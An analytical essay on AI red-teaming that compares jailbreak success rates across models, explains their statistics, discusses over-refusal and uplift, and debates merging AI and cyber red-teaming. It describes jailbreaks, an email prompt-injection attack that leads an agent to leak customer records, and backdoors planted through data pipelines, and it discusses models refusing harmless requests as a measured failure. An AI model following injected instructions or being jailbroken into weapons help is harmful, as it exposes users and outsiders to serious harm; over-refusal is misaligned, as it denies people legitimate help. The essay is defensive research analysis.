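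FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75 percent of the requests in a harm area. Suppose one works on 90 percent. If the judge's errors are spread evenly, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023, or about 69 percent, and the jailbreak will miss the cutoff. For a well-defended model, the judge's errors can inflate the measured rate instead. If attacks succeed 1 percent of the time, the measured rate will be about 3 percent, and three out of four apparent successes will be false alarms.

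In practice, a judge's errors are spread unevenly across target models. In FAR.AI's check, the judge made no false alarms on 100 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and two on 100 from GPT-5.5. A difference of one or two percentage points between strong models may therefore reflect the judge as much as the safeguards. A dynamic attacker makes the problem worse because it searches for high scores, which it can get by fooling the judge as well as by breaking the target. People therefore need to reread a sample of the attacks that the judge scored as successful, especially the surprising ones.

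### Who breaks, and at what price

Timm and colleagues tested the leading models of four companies in July 2026, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They drew 1,000 combinations of techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Running all 1,500 on every request would have been too expensive, so they first tried each combination on eight requests per harm area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, on the full set of 72.

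| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked against Grok in at least one harm area, compared with about 6 percent of the random ones. The expert's attacks and the random ones did well in the same harm areas, so the expert had mostly found better ways to attack the same weak points. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology against any of the four models.

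The average costs are FAR.AI's total spending on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. This average makes a model look cheap to break if ten of its jailbreaks are minor variations of one idea. An attacker also needs only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to find and confirm a single one, correcting for near-duplicates. In the areas where it had found jailbreaks, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was at least $14,200 in any area, if there was a jailbreak to find.

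All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, adds that the estimates measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same when the researchers changed the assumptions behind the estimates.

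In the same month, researchers at the networking company Cisco got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns and found no model fully resistant (reported in Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). This need not contradict FAR.AI's result, because one successful attack is enough to show that a model is not fully resistant, whereas FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on three quarters of the requests in an area.

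OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, and the AI security company Gray Swan covers several of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's chemical and biological tests use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks to estimate the chance that one attempt will succeed. On the chemical test in November 2026, the estimate was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On the biological test, it was 2.9 and 6.2 percent, respectively. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them, and it collects new attacks through public contests with cash prizes.

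In the contest it held that month, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8 percent. The rate was 11.4 percent against the most vulnerable model and 0.3 percent against the least vulnerable. Only 1,179 of the contestants broke any model.

Scale AI's test focuses on cyberattacks. People wrote its 1,849 single-turn prompts, which cover eight kinds of attacker ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to comply. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues tested six models on the prompts and used another model to judge the answers. The worst model, an open-weight one, produced violations on 44 percent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16 percent, and the best two were below 1 percent.

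These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because an attack success rate depends on the attacks, the requests and the judge as well as on the model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) gives an extreme example. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests when FAR.AI made them directly, and with up to 99.4 percent when FAR.AI added the same short text to each one.

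Even tests with the same name can differ in this way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* uses results from a version that puts 400 harmful requests to the model directly, while the original test wrapped its requests in 16 kinds of attack and used a different judge.

### Why the results are rates

A language model's output is normally partly random, so the model can refuse a prompt nine times and answer it the tenth. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible and suggest repeating the test many times. A single success proves that a violation is possible, but testers need a success rate to estimate how much effort it would take an attacker.

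Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra, at 1.4 percent per attempt, and about a 95 percent chance against Gemini 4 Neon, at 5.7 percent. After 300 attempts, the chance is above 98 percent for both. On these assumptions, a low rate mainly delays the attacker, which helps if someone is monitoring accounts and closes the attacker's account before an attempt succeeds.

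Real attempts are not independent, as Arena's test illustrates. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant of the 15 models, carried out dangerous requests in 44.2 percent of single runs. If the runs had been independent, five runs per request should have produced at least one success for about 95 percent of the requests, but 凤凰网科技 reports 68.3 percent. Some requests are much harder to get past a model than others, and repeating a hard one doesn't help much. In the extreme case, a model that always complied with 44 percent of requests and never with the rest would stay at 44 percent no matter how many times each request was repeated.

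Other kinds of dependence favor the attacker. People learn from refusals, so their twentieth attempt may be much better than their first. Skill also varies, as the small share of successful contestants in Gray Swan's competition suggests, so an average over all contestants is a poor estimate of what the best could do. The formula is therefore a rough guide that can be wrong in either direction.

A test with no successes also only limits how high the true success rate could be. If the true rate were 1 percent, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So after 300 failures, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 among 1,000 random combinations,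 so by this rule up to 0.3 percent of all combinations might work. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could be 300,000 working jailbreaks.

### Refusing too much

A model could get a perfect score on any of these jailbreak tests by refusing every request. Testers guard against this by measuring *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* uses 450 prompts, some that only sound dangerous and some similar ones that are unsafe. The lab classes this test as saturated too. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, points out that researchers have often measured over-refusal separately from resistance to jailbreaks, although improving a model on one can worsen it on the other. Its FORTRESS test measures both.

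In December 2026, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future*. The index combines four public tests, including a version of FORTRESS, with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. The score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models without any outside safety classifiers, since an attacker could do the same.

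The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. The weighting is also a matter of judgment, and giving refusals less weight could make a cautious model fall behind a more helpful one even if neither model changed.

Over-refusal is particularly harmful in cybersecurity. Oathout and colleagues note that the people who ask AI models for cybersecurity help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders, who need the same tools as attackers. Scale AI therefore writes four versions of each topic, each riskier than the last, and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

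### Whether the attacker gains anything

A successful jailbreak may not help a real attacker. If a tester spends a week getting a chatbot to recite something from a library book, the safeguards have failed, but a real attacker would have just read the book. On this view, a jailbreak matters only if it gives the attacker something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, which attack success rates don't measure.

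Oathout and colleagues use their 44 percent result to argue that refusing to tell a developer how a port scanner works protects nobody, because an attacker can turn to a more permissive model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's researchers also argue that attackers will try several models until one complies, but they conclude that every developer should therefore meet a minimum standard.

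Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different requests. One company's refusals achieve little when a permissive model can help just as much. The safeguards on the most capable models matter a great deal for requests that only those models can help with, at least until an open-weight model can help with them too.

To find out which case they are dealing with, testers have to measure *uplift*, the extra ability a person gets from the model. The most direct way is to give two groups the same task, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare how far they get. This is slow and expensive, and for weapons the groups can attempt only safe substitutes for the real task. Most tests instead rely on a proxy, such as asking what the user would still have to supply, as Scale AI does.

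*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with a US government center to study uplift and whether models recognize dangerous uses of legitimate chemistry.

FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate, so its success rates could include recipes that would fail. Earlier research found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, an effect called the *jailbreak tax*. Timm and colleagues cite newer work indicating that this effect disappears as models become more capable. If so, developers can't rely on it for protection.

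The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, came closer to testing real usefulness. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO staff posed as ordinary users in spring 2026 and got a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the power grid from each of the four chatbots in under 12 hours. A feasible plan can still contain nothing that a determined person couldn't have worked out alone, so this result doesn't fully answer the objection either.

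The objection is stronger for single facts than for help that takes many steps. Even if every step of a difficult procedure is public, a beginner may still fail because they can't tell which sources are right or why an attempt went wrong. Unlike a book, a model can answer those questions at any hour. If the model is an agent that carries out a cyberattack itself, the attacker may not need to understand the steps at all.

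## The case for a single discipline

An attacker can use either prompts or software flaws to attack an agent that reads email and runs programs, so it is awkward to divide the testing between two kinds of tester. In a September 2025 paper, Sinha and colleagues argue against dividing it. They consider AI red-teaming, which so far has mostly meant testing models, a specialized branch of cyber red-teaming. They want to merge the two communities by adding AI experts to cyber red teams or security experts to AI red teams.

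### From the weakest link to a merged team

The argument starts from the fact that companies rarely give customers a bare model. A chatbot, a self-driving car or an agent contains one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, which might check logins, store conversations, fetch documents and carry out the model's instructions. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a slide presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), likewise treats the model as one component alongside the platform, the other software and the human operator.

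The next step concerns attackers. Someone who wants a company's customer records doesn't care whether they come from a tricked model or a guessed password, and will take the easier route. If several routes lead to the same goal at costs *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ, the attack costs only

min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ).

Suppose it would cost an attacker $5,000 to talk a company's support chatbot into revealing customer records, and $200 to find an old employee password that still works. A red team that tests only the model might help the company raise the first cost to $50,000, but the attacker could still use the password for $200. A team that tests only the network could likewise get the password disabled and leave the chatbot vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues conclude that testing only one layer fails to imitate a real adversary, as a red team by definition should.

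Some attacks depend on both the model's behavior and the system around it. One example is prompt injection against agents, which NIST calls "agent hijacking". The injected instructions can arrive through emails, websites or code repositories. Suppose an assistant is allowed to read incoming mail, look up customer records and send replies. Each permission is reasonable, the mail server has no flaw, and the model refuses when a stranger asks for the records in a chat. An email with hidden instructions might still get the assistant to send out the records.

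Sinha and colleagues point out that components can be safe individually and unsafe together. A system can also be secure despite having insecure parts, if other controls surround them. In the example, the company could stop the assistant from sending records to outside addresses, even if nobody can train the model to ignore every hidden instruction. Someone testing the model alone would probably miss both the attack and the fix.

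Finally, security teams already have rules of engagement, structured threat modeling, disclosure procedures and shared collections of tools, such as Metasploit and Kali Linux. Sinha and colleagues expect that extending these to AI will be easier, faster and cheaper than starting again. They propose that the client and the red team agree in advance on which attackers to imitate and what evidence the client needs for repairs, and that the client give legal protection to testers who act in good faith.

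CISA's *AI Red Teaming* (November 2024) makes the related argument that AI red-teaming is part of software testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which developers have practiced for more than four decades. It warns AI evaluators against reinventing existing methods. But software testing also covers failures that involve no attacker, so one can accept CISA's point about existing methods and still doubt that cyber red teams should take over AI red-teaming.

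### Ninety-nine papers and sixty-nine

Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming, by the stages of an engagement each paper mentioned, to show that the two communities work apart. All of the AI papers described a red team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. However, none of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work (agreeing on scope and rules), scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software.

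The counts come from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a technical report the Software Engineering Institute published the same year. Six of its seven authors also wrote the position paper, so the evidence is not independent of the argument. The institute also has some stake in the answer because it published a guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, one of the practices that Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to adopt.

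*What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025), a summary by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks. About 1 percent examined training data, 5 percent examined databases from which a model retrieves documents, and none examined the infrastructure that runs the model. It elsewhere puts the share of jailbreaking at 85 percent without explaining the difference, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

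Sinha and colleagues call the review systematic but don't explain how its papers were selected, and neither does Adversa AI. The selection could have produced part of the result. If the reviewers classed a paper as AI red-teaming whenever its target was a model, every AI paper would attack an AI component by definition. They would also have put any paper by a security team that attacked a model in the AI category, leaving no such papers in the cyber category.

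The finding about stages is more informative because the definition of AI red-teaming doesn't prevent a paper from mentioning its scope or a network scan. If the 99 papers were a random sample, finding none that mention either would suggest that at most about 3 percent of all such papers do. But we can't rely on that estimate without knowing how the papers were selected.

Stages can also be missing because they don't apply. A researcher who publishes a new jailbreak for a downloaded model has no client to negotiate with and no network to scan. Such papers report a technique, so it would be odd to criticize them as incomplete engagements.

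Still, other researchers reached a similar conclusion. Majumdar and colleagues found a "critical disconnect" between AI red-teaming and established security practice, and thought that AI testers focused too narrowly on models. They propose more than merging two technical teams, because they regard red-teaming as a way of thinking that managers, lawyers and risk staff can also use, for instance to anticipate problems after a product's release.

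### What companies do but don't publish

Papers are a poor guide to what happens inside companies. Sinha, Feffer and Heidari, who worked on both 2025 papers, acknowledged this in a 2024 survey with other researchers. They wrote that their public cases could not reflect the full range of practice because disclosure was limited, and that companies might be red-teaming effectively "behind closed doors." The same caution applies to the 99 papers.

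*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft team that imitates real attacks on whole systems. One of its eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system." Researchers commonly compute gradients to learn how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, but attackers often don't need to. Another lesson is that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. Microsoft's experience supports Sinha and colleagues' view that the combined approach is workable, but weakens the impression that AI red teams neglect it.

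Published research has also moved since the review. Srivastava and colleagues, who selected their papers under the PRISMA guidelines for systematic reviews, describe a decisive shift toward testing applications built on language models. These include agents that read email, browse the web and operate other tools. Sinha and colleagues had predicted that AI red-teaming would have to pay more attention to systems. But most of the work that Srivastava and colleagues describe still tests what the application writes or does, so a developer with badly protected servers could pass.

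The complaint about immature tools is still partly valid. Sinha and colleagues described the available AI tools as mostly research code that nobody maintained regularly and that ignored the software around the model. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, report that operators still spent weeks assembling attacks, prompt transformations and scoring methods by hand, and spent more time on this than on probing the target. The three work at the security company Dreadnode and present an AI agent that they say reduces the job from weeks to hours. If it does, better tools are arriving without a merger of the two professions, so the lack of good tools is a weaker reason to merge them.

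### Whether a shared target needs a shared team

The weakest-link argument shows that somebody has to test the whole system. Two specialist teams could do that if they agreed on a common scope, exchanged findings and attacked the connections together. But neither might test for something like the email attack, because the model team could treat it as a software problem and the security team could treat it as a model problem. A merged team isn't divided this way, though it may neglect whichever half its leaders understand less well. The comparison of papers can't show which arrangement works better, because it doesn't compare the results of merged and separate teams.

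Sinha and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how much merging they want. In their abstract they write of merging the teams, but in their conclusion they call for closer collaboration and integrated programs, which two separate teams could provide. The weaker proposal is much easier to defend. Surgeons and psychiatrists belong to one profession and share rules on consent and record-keeping, but they are not expected to do each other's work.

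The easiest-route argument can also favor testing the model alone. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent could in principle steal a model's weights, but that would be very expensive, whereas FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak can cost only a few hundred dollars. Hardly any such attacker would choose theft, so a test that uses only prompts may imitate them quite well.

The case for joint testing depends on the harm, and is strongest for products that give a model access to private data or let it take actions. For example, an attacker could realistically get customer records through passwords, hidden instructions or direct requests.

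### The Internet, the cloud and connected devices

Sinha and colleagues answer the worry that AI is too unusual for security teams by pointing to earlier technologies. They say that as the Internet, cloud services and connected devices spread, cyber red-teaming brought some structure to each new area and adapted to it. They cover all three in one sentence, with one reference each, and give little detail about how long the changes took or what went wrong.

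Their example of self-driving vehicles is more helpful. Security specialists developed virtual simulators to assess whether an attack on a vehicle's communications could cause a collision. A collision is a physical harm, and judging it takes knowledge of roads and braking as well as networks. Security testing can therefore handle more than stolen or altered data.

In all of these cases, however, the attacker typically breaks into a system or interferes with it, while a jailbreaker with a valid account doesn't have to do either. The social media companies' struggle with harassment and disinformation is a closer precedent, and Singh and colleagues' history doesn't show cyber red teams taking on that problem.

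A defender of the single discipline could reply that safeguards are a kind of access control. The developer has decided that ordinary users should not get certain outputs, and a jailbreak gets around that decision, much as a customer might edit a web address to see someone else's bill. I see no reason in the nerve-agent case to reject this comparison where it concerns the bypass itself.

However, the comparison covers only getting past the safeguard. It doesn't help determine whether the resulting recipe would work. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages a lonely user's delusions in an ordinary conversation, where nobody has bypassed a safeguard.

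### New risks and outside experts

Sinha and colleagues concede much of this. They write that traditional cyber red-teaming deals mainly with harm to organizations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. AI systems can also affect users' mental health or help people attack others, social risks that Sinha and colleagues place beyond the usual scope of cybersecurity. They add that an autonomous system might act against its developer's intentions, in which case the software itself is the adversary. The nearest parallel they find in security is the insider threat, an employee who turns against the employer.

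Sinha and colleagues also accept that AI failures are harder to find and explain. A common software flaw comes from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong access setting, that someone can find in the code. A model may fail only in rare circumstances, and its developers may be unable to tell why. But Sinha and colleagues point out that closed-source software can be opaque to testers too, and that security teams have some experience with flaws that nobody can fully patch. They recommend randomized testing and new methods for finding rare failures.

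These concessions fit poorly with their reply to critics, which is that even if AI and software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not. They argue that attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems. But two weaknesses can be equally useful to an attacker and still need different repairs, just as a burglar can get in through a loose window or past a gullible doorman, though repairing the window is a different job from training the doorman.

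For the social harms, Sinha and colleagues advise cyber red teams to consult outside experts, such as chemists or virologists on weapons and psychologists or sociologists on psychological harm. They also want teams to limit testers' exposure to disturbing material and provide recovery services. In a nerve-agent test run this way, a chemist would help decide which requests matter and whether the answers are dangerous. The cyber red team would contribute rules of engagement, record-keeping and experience in getting past defenses.

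## The case for separate disciplines

In the merged team that Sinha and colleagues propose, the chemist is a consultant. A critic could answer that the chemist's work matters most in a nerve-agent test, because the danger is to people outside the company, and that skill in getting past defenses is secondary. Several writers have made a similar distinction, but they don't all define it the same way.

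### Accidents and attacks

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two fields by intent. AI safety means avoiding unintended harm, such as from design flaws, and AI security means withstanding deliberate attacks. They think each needs its own "toolbox", and illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number she computes from the message and Bob can recompute. In a simplified version, she sends the digits 4, 1 and 7 with their sum, 12. If noise turns the 1 into a 5, Bob gets a sum of 16 and knows something went wrong. But an intruder, Eve, could change the digits to 9, 1 and 7 and the checksum to 17, and Bob would notice nothing. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

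The example shows that the right tool can depend on whether there is an intelligent opponent. But a tester who steals weights and a tester who jailbreaks a chatbot both imitate such an opponent, so the example doesn't distinguish between them. Lin and colleagues class jailbreaks and prompt injection as security problems, and they list red-teaming as a security method, citing Anthropic's study of crowdworkers. By their definition, a chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training has a safety problem, while one that an attacker tricks into writing malicious code has a security problem.

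Khlaaf, who classifies by the direction of the harm, would put the nerve agent under safety because the victims are outside the system. Two of the clearest accounts therefore disagree about the case that matters most here. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) avoids the problem by using more categories. In misuse the adversary is the user, in misalignment it is the AI system, and in mistakes there is no adversary. A fourth category covers harms from interactions among many agents, with no single agent at fault. This seems more accurate than classifying deliberate misuse as either safety or security.

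Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the best reason for security specialists to care about jailbreaks. They argue that breaking a safeguard is a security failure because the developer meant it to hold, even if the bomb-making instructions the jailbroken model gives are useless. They count it as a loss of integrity, which in their usage covers a system's intended functions as well as its data. This is a good argument for studying how safeguards break, but it doesn't establish which requests a safeguard should block.

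### Hazard analysis and threat modeling

Khlaaf argues that threat modeling suits harm done to a system, while hazard analysis, which comes from safety engineering, suits harm that a system causes. In a hazard analysis, assessors describe who will use the system and where, then list its hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, combine the two ratings into a risk index, and propose ways to reduce the risk. Then they rate the hazards again and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

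Khlaaf gives the example of a program that misses skin cancer in patients with darker skin because its training data represented them poorly. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as probable. A threat model would miss this problem because nobody attacked the program.

Hazard analysis has the opposite weakness, because an attacker can change the likelihood. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to trigger every time a failure that happens by accident once in a million. If *L*(*x*) is the loss that an input *x* causes, someone preventing accidents can try to reduce the average loss over ordinary use,

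E[*L*(*x*)],

while someone defending against attackers has to reduce the largest loss over all the inputs an attacker could choose,

max *L*(*x*).

If one prompt in a million makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, and the chatbot receives ten million prompts a day, it will give such instructions by accident about ten times a day. Once somebody posts a working prompt on a forum, the number of dangerous responses depends instead on how many people read the forum.

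Khlaaf accepts that estimating likelihoods for AI is an unsolved problem, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Hazard analysis also needs a defined use, which general-purpose models lack. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a model, much as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. This is practical for a chatbot that summarizes a hospital's notes, but much less so for a public chatbot that takes questions on any subject.

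Khlaaf suggests placing threat modeling inside a larger safety assessment. This would also merge the two disciplines rather than separate them, but in the opposite direction from the merger Sinha and colleagues want.

### When nobody is attacking

A model can harm someone who asks an innocent question, and a team that considers only attackers may neglect easy ways to prevent this. Qi and colleagues give the example of safeguards that a determined attacker can bypass but that still reduce accidental harm. A security tester who bypasses such a safeguard may call it worthless, so it is more informative to test it with both ordinary requests and attacks and to report the results separately.

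The best reply is that a test with no adversary isn't red-teaming. The skin cancer program needed ordinary testing on a wider range of patients, and Google DeepMind likewise expects standard safety engineering to handle most mistakes. On this view, accidents are a reason to use the word "red-teaming" less, but have little bearing on how to organize tests that do involve an adversary.

I think the reply is mostly right, though the boundary between attackers and ordinary users is blurred. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system provocative inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. The most successful strategies at DEF CON also looked much like normal prompting. Someone playing an attacker will therefore find some failures that ordinary users would have run into anyway.

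### Harm to outsiders

A bank that hires penetration testers owns the systems they attack and would bear much of the loss from a real break-in, so it can reasonably decide which risks to accept. An AI developer that settles for a jailbreak success rate of 1 percent accepts a risk on behalf of people who don't know the test took place.

Liability for AI is unsettled, but even with legal liability, a developer could well lose less from a successful jailbreak than the victims do. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with no safeguards could be liable for harm its model causes. But if the company followed best practice and users got around the safeguards, a court might decide that the users, not the company, caused the harm.

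But ordinary security failures, such as the hijacking of a self-driving car, also hurt outsiders. Stealing a company's customer records harms the customers too, and hacking a medical device can injure a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration issued cybersecurity guidance for such devices in 2014 because its existing safety rules had not ensured that manufacturers considered attackers.

Harm to third parties therefore doesn't distinguish the two kinds of testing. Because of that risk, somebody should represent outsiders when the developer agrees on the scope with either kind of team.

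### Who decides what is harmful

Access logs can often show whether a tester copied a file without permission, but they can't show whether a political message was harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examined a published jailbreak study whose researchers had written ten supposedly forbidden requests for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. For political activities, the study reported success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests; seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model could therefore have answered all ten and clearly violated the policy only once. The adult-content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

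Testers differ widely in how they define harm. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some instructions never stated what counted as harmful, while others gave criteria for many categories. The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had a model carry out attacks under each. Attacks succeeded 15.1 percent of the time under instructions that defined harm and 18.7 percent under those that didn't, but the definitions may not have caused the difference, because the five original sets also differed in other ways. The stronger finding is that naming a different kind of harm in the instructions changed the odds of success almost as much as switching to a different target model.

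*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how hard it is for outsiders to settle such disputes. For example, Facebook's systems against spam, hate speech and harassment apply a complicated rulebook. Someone may report an error that looks damning but is an understandable mistake for a system that makes millions of decisions. Facebook could also dismiss a valid report by saying the system is within its normal error rate, which an outsider can't check. Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to decide such cases. A company that pays for reports has the same difficulty, and Google has declined to pay for jailbreaks.

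The Facebook example also supports the opposite view. Companies already run large operations against fraud and abuse, and their own policies define what counts as an offense. Even "unauthorized access" means breaking a rule that the system's owner made, and Khlaaf notes that the scores security specialists use to rank vulnerabilities are subjective. Governments have also stretched the word "security" to cover abuse. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary told a parliamentary committee that its work covered fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical weapons and cyberattacks (Kyle, 2025).

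This argument is strong for some harms and weak for others. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help make a nerve agent, although people may disagree about whether a particular chemistry question goes too far. People disagree much more about stereotyping and political persuasion. The argument therefore separates only some behavioral elicitation from security testing.

Chouldechova and colleagues also take their remedy from security. They recommend that testers write a probabilistic threat model, specifying what counts as success, what mix of harmful requests the test should represent, and what resources the attacker has. Writing one would have exposed the problem with the ten political requests before anyone ran the test, but it would not have settled who should decide what political help a chatbot may give.

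### Borrowing a structure too early

Sinha and colleagues also say their opponents worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI red-teaming while the technology is changing quickly. They cite a TrojAI post, Peterson's *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* (2025), which makes a somewhat different argument. It says that AI red-teaming needs distinct skills and that retrofitting existing security teams is "inadequate and potentially dangerous." Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, which sells AI security and benefits if customers believe this.

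Cattell and colleagues make a better case. The main public catalog of software vulnerabilities, CVE, accepts only weaknesses that affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model's bias against some applicants may affect none of these. Users also expect models to make some mistakes, so one spam message that gets through a filter is hardly worth reporting, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter is. To fix a flaw, a developer may have to retrain the model or narrow its purpose, whereas a programmer could fix ordinary software by correcting a line of code. Some researchers therefore want separate reporting systems, such as the one *FLARE-AI* (2026) proposes.

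*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, adds that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation." If so, nobody can be confident which structure would suit the field.

The history of CVE is a partial answer. CVE began in 1999, but standard ways to name products, score severity and classify weaknesses came only in the mid-2000s, the last of these by combining several earlier efforts. So security specialists started sharing reports well before they agreed on how to describe them. Cattell and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism and keep the basic practice of coordinated disclosure.

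The worry is most justified for categories and scores. If AI testers adopt a definition of "vulnerability" that leaves out bias, they may stop looking for it. A written scope and a record of what the testers tried carry much less risk, because testers can keep using both even if they change what they look for.

### Separate methods or separate teams

These arguments support separate methods better than separate teams. Testers need to estimate how often accidents happen, search for the worst an attacker could do, and agree on a rule before testing for contested harms, but one team can do all of this. Lin and colleagues draw a sharp distinction but still recommend cross-functional teams and red-teaming that covers both safety and security. The founder of Microsoft's AI red team, writing in SC Media, describes drawing on technical experts, life scientists and social scientists. Even Peterson's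 dedicated AI teams would include security professionals.

The best argument for some organizational separation is that a merged team may neglect part of its job. Qi and colleagues counted the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times in a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models. Word counts are crude evidence, but Qi and colleagues also found that such reports rarely discussed vulnerability to attack in any systematic way.

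The UK institute shows the opposite risk, that work on harms involving no attacker is easy to cut from an organization whose stated purpose is security. According to Fortune (2025), the government said that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and a government could drop work on bias whatever the institute was called.

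A developer could reduce this risk by setting aside a separate budget for testing accidental and contested harms and giving someone the authority to insist on those tests. The chemist and the penetration tester could still work together on testing the nerve agent case.

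## Whether the two need different threat models

A chemist and a penetration tester who work on the same engagement have to agree on whom they are imitating and what that person wants. An attacker can break in or write prompts, and either method can lead to a stolen asset or a harmful answer. Giving each tester a separate threat model, one about an intruder who wants the weights and the other about a chatbot user who wants a recipe, would treat the difference in method and the difference in result as one.

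| Means | Result: a compromised asset | Result: harmful behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | The attacker extracts training data | The attacker gets weapons advice with a jailbreak |
| Intrusion or tampering | The attacker steals the weights | The attacker plants a backdoor through the data pipeline |

Weight theft is the standard example of a threat for penetration testing, and a jailbreak that elicits weapons information is the standard example for behavioral elicitation. Training-data extraction and backdoors involve both kinds of testing. An attacker can extract training data with only an account and perhaps a jailbreak, but the model leaks confidential data, and the victims may be people whose phone numbers or books were in the training set. An attacker plants a backdoor by corrupting the data pipeline, but the harm comes later, when the finished model misbehaves. If a developer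 makes one team responsible for prompts and another for stolen assets, both could claim data extraction, and neither would clearly be responsible for backdoors.

The table is a simplification. "Tampering" is a strong word for publishing web pages that a developer chooses to collect, and some attackers neither send prompts nor break in. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a flaw in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that let an eavesdropper reconstruct encrypted answers from the lengths of their tokens.

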